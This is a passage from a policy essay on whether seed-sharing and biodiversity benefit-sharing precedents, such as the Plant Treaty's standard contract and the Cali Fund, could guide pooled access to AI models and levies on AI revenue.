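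The largest difference between sharing crop samples and sharing AI is the risk of misuse. The SMTA restricts what a breeder may do with a sample but does not vet the breeder, which is reasonable for most seeds. An AI developer could add vetting by offering two versions of the same model. Anyone could use the version with strong safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a legitimate need could apply for the one with fewer restrictions.

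A pool could offer the safeguarded version to all its members on uniform terms, but someone would have to judge applicants for the less restricted one. If the developer judged them, a private company would decide which countries' experts got the stronger tool. If an international body judged them, its members would soon argue about whether a rival government's cybersecurity laboratory should qualify. Dennis and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose restrictions improved security but also created lasting and increasingly contentious inequalities between countries with nuclear weapons and those without.

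### What a standard contract would have to settle

A standard contract for AI access could spare everyone repeated bargaining, as the SMTA does, but it would have to cover more.

An AI pool would need to define who could use it. The seed pool serves even countries outside the treaty, but AI companies have been more selective. According to Dennis and colleagues, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Belarus in January 2025. A contract open to every member would override choices that companies and their governments now make for themselves, but keeping those exclusions would make the pool much less multilateral.

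Permitted purposes for AI would be harder to define than the treaty's "research, breeding and training for food and agriculture", because people can use the same model to plan a vaccination campaign or a cyberattack. One solution is to share narrower applications for health, farming or public services, which Dennis and colleagues consider less risky. Another is to share general models and monitor their use. Cloud providers could classify the jobs that customers run to check that nobody is training a dangerous model on shared compute. However, recipient governments may not want a foreign company watching how their ministries use AI.

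The safety conditions would also need regular revision. The SMTA's payment terms have not changed despite twelve years of talks, and leaving safety terms unchanged for that long while models improved would be much worse. Members might therefore put the technical conditions in an annex that an expert body could revise without consensus among members. They would have to trust that body a great deal, and there was little trust at Lima.

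Onward transfer is simple for seeds, since the next recipient signs the same contract. The drafters of an AI agreement would have to decide whether a national agency could resell access to a hosted model or build services on it, and, if weights were shared, whether the terms applied to modified versions. They would also need a rule for new models trained on the shared model's answers. Such a model can gain some of the original's abilities without copying its weights, much as a breeder can now take a trait without taking the seed.

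Withdrawal of access matters most to countries that fear dependence. A contract could list the permitted grounds for cutting off a user, require notice and keep essential services running in the meantime. Penalties could also increase in steps. Garrido-Merchán applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources and found that durable arrangements tend to have graduated sanctions and low-cost ways of resolving conflicts. A provider might first limit a user's volume, then suspend risky functions, and end access only for serious or repeated breaches. In an emergency, it would need to act immediately and justify its decision later.

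Disputes could go to arbitration, as they can under the SMTA, and an international body could act for users who cannot afford a case. But if the US government ordered an American company to stop serving a country, the company would obey the government rather than an arbitrator. The companies' home states would have to bind themselves by treaty, and they would probably still insist on an exception for national security. A broad exception would leave recipients with little protection just when they needed it.

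### Would markets do the job anyway?

There is a good case that countries don't need to pool access to AI. Dennis and colleagues report that by January 2025 the leading AI services were available in most countries, and that users in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, hundreds of millions of times. Prices were falling quickly. Most people can benefit from a model without training one, just as most farmers can grow wheat without breeding it.

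The usual answer starts with cost. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least 20% of average income per person in low-income countries. Moderate use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. These prices are nearly two years old, and the cost of a given level of ability tends to fall, so the cost argument may weaken with time.

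Infrastructure is a harder problem. About a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access, and in Sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. Free model weights are of limited use to people who can't run them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) argues that a system can have an open licence and still be out of reach for most people because the data, compute and expertise are elsewhere.

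Even without a pool, subsidies can address prices, and investment in electricity, cables and devices can address infrastructure. A pool would help most with dependence, because common terms could stop any one company or government from changing the conditions of access alone. Open weights give some protection for models already published, but developers don't have to publish the weights of their next models. But control over access is also what the leading AI states have most reason to keep.

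### What governments have built so far

Dennis and colleagues examined existing schemes in January 2025 and found none large or inclusive enough to count as comprehensive and global. Public compute programmes existed in the United States, Britain and the European Union, but they mostly served researchers in rich countries. The United States had pledged $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries. Its Export-Import Bank had authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI technology. The bank's total is about a tenth of the estimated $78 million worth of compute used to train GPT-4.

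Belfield reports that France's national AI commission recommended a €500 million international fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. That mechanism is closer to a shared compute scheme for poorer countries than existing national programmes are.

Little had changed by mid-2026. Garrido-Merchán's examples of pooled public compute were still the national American AI Research Resource and the regional EuroHPC in Europe. The examples for data were mainly trusts, cooperatives and consortia, rather than a common pool among states. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* found that no AI system had yet been formally recognized as a digital public good.

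There is also no obvious body to negotiate a larger scheme. The Plant Treaty's drafters could work through FAO, to which nearly every country already belonged. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most significant international efforts to govern AI. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations review of seven such initiatives outside the UN, which found that only the G7 countries had joined all seven and that 118 countries had joined none.

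## Could a payment rule like the treaty's share the returns from AI?

Countries could leave access to AI to the market and still share the money AI earns. They would avoid arguing over who may use which model, but they would have to agree on a payment rule. They would need to choose a trigger, which makes a company liable to pay, and a base, which is the sum the rate applies to, such as the sales of one product, all of a company's sales, or its profits. They would also have to decide whether the rule is compulsory or voluntary, and a compulsory rule needs someone able to enforce it.

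Under the Plant Treaty's ordinary rule, a company owes money when it sells a closed variety that contains pooled material. The AI equivalent would be a charge on products built from a common pool of data. Under a sector-wide levy, every AI company above a certain size would have to pay, whatever it had trained on. A subscription, like the one developing countries sought for seeds, would charge for access to the pool.

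A product trigger requires evidence of what went into the product, while a levy requires only a definition of the sector, although that could be hard to apply to, say, a bank that builds its own models. A subscription is the easiest to administer, because the pool's operator can refuse access to companies that don't pay. But unlike a levy, a subscription depends on having a pool, and it would raise little unless that pool held something developers needed and could not get elsewhere.

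The treaty also has limited power to compel anyone, because the SMTA binds only those who sign it and no one has to sign. A compulsory AI levy would need national laws, because no international body can tax companies directly.

### What the treaty's rates would raise

An AI company with $50 billion in yearly sales would owe $250 million a year at the treaty's crop-wide rate of 0.5%, nearly seven times everything the Benefit-sharing Fund had received by May 2025. At 0.77%, it would owe $385 million if all its sales met the conditions for payment, or $77 million if only $10 billion of them did.

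For a real company, it would be harder to settle which revenue the levy should cover. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported revenue of a little over $400 billion for 2025, and 0.5% of that is about $2 billion. But most of the revenue came from advertising, and Google uses AI to answer searches and place advertisements without selling AI to the person searching. A levy on AI products alone would miss the advertising income and encourage companies to bundle AI with something else. Covering all revenue would make the levy easier to audit but would also tax business that has little to do with AI.

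A charge on sales can also apply to the same money twice. If a developer sells model access to a software firm, and the firm includes that cost in the price of its own product, both would pay the charge on that amount.

Dennis and colleagues put the number of people in extreme poverty at nearly 700 million, so even $250 million in cash would come to about 36 cents each. Giving each of them $100 a year would take $70 billion, or 0.5% of $14 trillion in sales. At rates close to the treaty's, the money would do more good if it paid for things that people can share, such as internet connections or public health software.

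### How a product trigger could fail

Suppose Kenya, Peru and Nepal put farm records into a common pool, and a developer trains a general model on these records and trillions of tokens from other sources. When a Brazilian farmer asks the model about potato blight, people will rarely be able to tell whether the answer depended on Peru's records.

The rule could cover any model trained on pooled data, whatever its outputs. This would resemble the SMTA, which sets no minimum share of pooled ancestry. But using even one small pooled dataset would make all the model's sales subject to the charge, so a developer could reasonably use outside data instead. A minimum share would reduce that risk for developers, but they could stay below it by adding more outside data. Only the developer would know the proportions, so the fund would depend on self-reporting, much as FAO does now.

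The treaty's exemption for open varieties would create another gap if applied to AI. Developers of open-weight models would not have to pay, even if they earned billions by hosting the models or selling related services.

There is still a good case for the exemption. A programmer in Nairobi can adapt a published model without asking its developer, which may be worth more to Kenya than a small share of a levy. Charging for publication would also discourage companies from sharing models that other countries want. But a full exemption would give developers a financial reason to publish models that are too dangerous to release.

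A narrower exemption could cover publication but not hosted services, even those that run on open models. It would need a strict definition of "open", like the SMTA's. Otherwise a company could avoid paying by publishing its weights under a licence that stopped competitors from building on them.

### The Cali Fund

In 2024, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) tried to avoid the tracing problem when they created the Cali Fund to collect contributions from users of digital sequence information. The fund began operating in February 2025.

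The CBD's founding decision suggests that companies pay 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue if they exceed two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The two payments are equal at a profit margin of 10%, and a company with a higher margin would pay less at the revenue rate. The illustrative AI company would owe $50 million at the revenue rate, a fifth of what it would owe at the treaty's crop-wide rate.

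This is a closer precedent for AI than a contract tied to samples. The payment depends on a company's sector and its use of sequence data, so nobody has to show which plant or country contributed to a given product. The fund also covers data that are already public, as an AI levy would have to. A company that pays gets a certificate covering all its use of such data that year. The list of sectors includes AI services related to sequence data.

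It only partly removes the trigger problem, since a company in a listed sector owes nothing if it uses no sequence data, directly or indirectly. An AI levy tied to the use of public data would need a similar test, though almost every developer of general models would count as a user.

The decision states that companies "should" contribute and only invites governments to encourage them. The fund's designers had mentioned the possibility of raising $1 billion a year. By October 2026 it had collected $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Two British companies, Prozomix and TierraViva AI, had paid $5,000 and $1,000, and the Belgian company E-BIOM had paid $1,085. Two others had pledged a total of $3,571.

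Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a Paris think tank, told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. Companies have also asked for safeguards on spending and for assurance that countries will accept the certificates, so that they don't pay twice. The pharmaceutical industry's international federation objects to the design itself. It told AFP that the fund overlaps with existing law and rests on a misunderstanding of how companies use data to discover medicines. The federation had earlier called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale, according to documents described in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN’s Nature* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026).

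A draft study for the convention estimated that the mechanism could raise between $5 million and $1 billion a year. Even the lowest estimate is about 700 times what the fund had collected. The Covington lawyers Van Vooren and Gevrenova report that reaching the upper end would require clear rules on who pays, how much, and whether payment ends exposure to national claims. Van Vooren represents industry on the fund's steering committee and has an interest in that last condition, but the condition is reasonable. Clear rules alone, however, would not answer Landry's point about competitors.

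The conference in Yerevan in October 2026 was supposed to fix the thresholds and rates. Carbon Brief reports that countries approved all the major texts, but the president's draft on sequence data (CBD) did not settle them. It reaffirmed the suggested rates, sent a study of them to a subsidiary body and created a working group. Under the draft, the steering committee could distribute money before the next conference only if the Cali Fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected. Varshney, in *CBD COP17*, concluded that the conference as a whole ended with "little more than postponed decisions". The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) announced nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding from other sources and did not mention the Cali Fund.

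The draft also included a request for a study of payments based on particular products and services. Such payments would again require tracing what went into each product or service, though they might seem fairer to a company that uses sequence data in only a few of its products.

Payment also would not settle whether the people who provided the data had agreed to its use. Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), which carries the words of the CBD Alliance network, warned against extracting and commercialising the South's genetic resources without prior informed consent. Countries could make the same complaint about an AI levy if it became a licence to use their data without asking.

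### Who would pay under the AI proposals

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. Under it, AI companies would make a binding commitment, before they knew which of them would succeed, to give away part of any extremely large future profits. The proposal measures those profits as a share of world economic output. Even 0.1% of that output is now more than $100 billion, over twice the illustrative company's total sales, so that company would pay nothing.

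Signing the promise costs a company little, since payment is due only at a threshold it probably expects never to reach. Poorer countries might therefore wait a long time for money, or never receive any. Enforcement would depend on courts and on whoever the contract entitled to sue. By the time payment fell due, the company might be powerful enough to renegotiate.

OpenAI's history gives some reason for that worry. The company once capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. This was OpenAI's own arrangement and not a Windfall Clause, but it was a similar promise about future profits. OpenAI dropped the cap when it needed a more conventional structure, in a restructuring completed in October 2025 that gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the shares.

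Dennis and colleagues outline three ways of sharing proceeds: cash transfers, equity in AI companies, and a global AI development fund. If the money came from a tax, governments could collect it every year and enforce it at home, but recipients abroad could not easily make them pass it on. With equity, companies would hand over shares once, and nobody would have to define AI revenue. Courts can enforce shareholders' rights, but a fast-growing company may pay no dividends for years. Recipients could sell their shares sooner but would then give up later gains. A development fund would be a way to distribute money, but someone would still have to supply it.

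The United Nations' advisory body on AI called for a global fund in 2024, financed by public and private contributions in money or in kind. Governments responded that September, in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact, by asking the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for "voluntary" financing options. In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That is correct for Alphabet. However, no company or government would have to pay, and there is no suggested rate like the Cali Fund's.

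Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. They base this claim on human rights, the good that technology could do, the luck of where people are born, the shared history of knowledge, and injustice in the world economy. If they are right, their argument would justify a broader duty to pay, one that doesn't depend on proof that a company used anyone's data. This favours a sector-wide levy over payments triggered by particular products. But they concede that it is unclear who bears the duties that follow from human rights, and they offer no detailed plan for sharing the benefits. Their argument therefore doesn't establish who should pay, when, or who could compel them.

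The differences are large even for the same company:

| Rule | Yearly payment from a company with $50 billion in sales | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty-style product trigger at 0.77% | $0 to $385 million | A party with rights under the contract |
| Compulsory sector-wide levy at 0.5% | $250 million | National tax authorities |
| Cali Fund's suggested revenue rate | $50 million | Nobody |
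| Windfall Clause | $0 | Courts, once profits passed the threshold |
| UN global fund | Whatever the company chose to give | Nobody |

### Would a compulsory levy be worth it?

A levy would reduce the return on building AI, so some investors might put their money elsewhere. The effect depends heavily on whether the levy is charged on sales or profits. A charge of 0.5% of sales takes 5% of the profits of a company with a 10% margin, but 25% of the profits of one with a 2% margin, and it adds to the losses of an unprofitable company. A charge on profits would avoid this problem, although companies can often reduce the profits they report. Size thresholds like the Cali Fund's would at least protect small firms.

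Complicated rules may cost companies more than the payments themselves. Van Vooren and Gevrenova estimate that a large company spends several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year complying with national rules on genetic resources. All the governments that reported income from those rules received about $6.2 million a year in total. The compliance estimate comes from lawyers who advise such companies, but it supports choosing a simple levy over any rule that requires tracing.

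The political objection is harder to answer, because governments have little reason to tax their own leading companies to benefit other countries, especially if rival companies pay nothing. Carbon Brief notes that developed countries failed to meet their commitment to raise at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025. Some major economies at Yerevan wanted emerging economies to become donors too. That argument would surely return over AI, since China is home to some of the leading developers but often negotiates alongside developing countries.

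Other governments could tax AI sales to their own residents, wherever the seller was based, and put part of the money into a common fund. This would treat American and Chinese companies alike. However, Canada abandoned a digital services tax in 2025 under pressure from the United States, so small markets would need to act together. France set a more encouraging precedent in 2006, when it began charging airline passengers a solidarity levy, which it still charges, to help buy medicines for poorer countries, although it was taxing tickets rather than an industry it regarded as a strategic asset.

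The leading AI states might agree to a levy if recipient countries had to meet safety standards in return, but the money would then give those states a way to pressure the recipients.

Some of the money might also go to administration or to people it was not meant for. Brazil's national benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on administration and related costs between 2020 and May 2025, according to Van Vooren and Gevrenova. That was about 16% of the monetary benefits Brazil reported, though fixed costs could take up a smaller share of a larger fund. The Cali Fund's rules require national bodies to meet international financial standards and report on results, and at least half of the money should support indigenous peoples and local communities. The fund has raised too little money to test these safeguards.

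Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that providing technology can work better than sending money, partly because foreign aid often comes with conditions and distortions. Dennis and colleagues likewise favour starting with basic digital infrastructure and applications for development. Such spending is easier to inspect than a transfer to a government's general budget. But a donor that pays only for technology may choose what its own companies sell, so recipient countries would need a say in the purchases.
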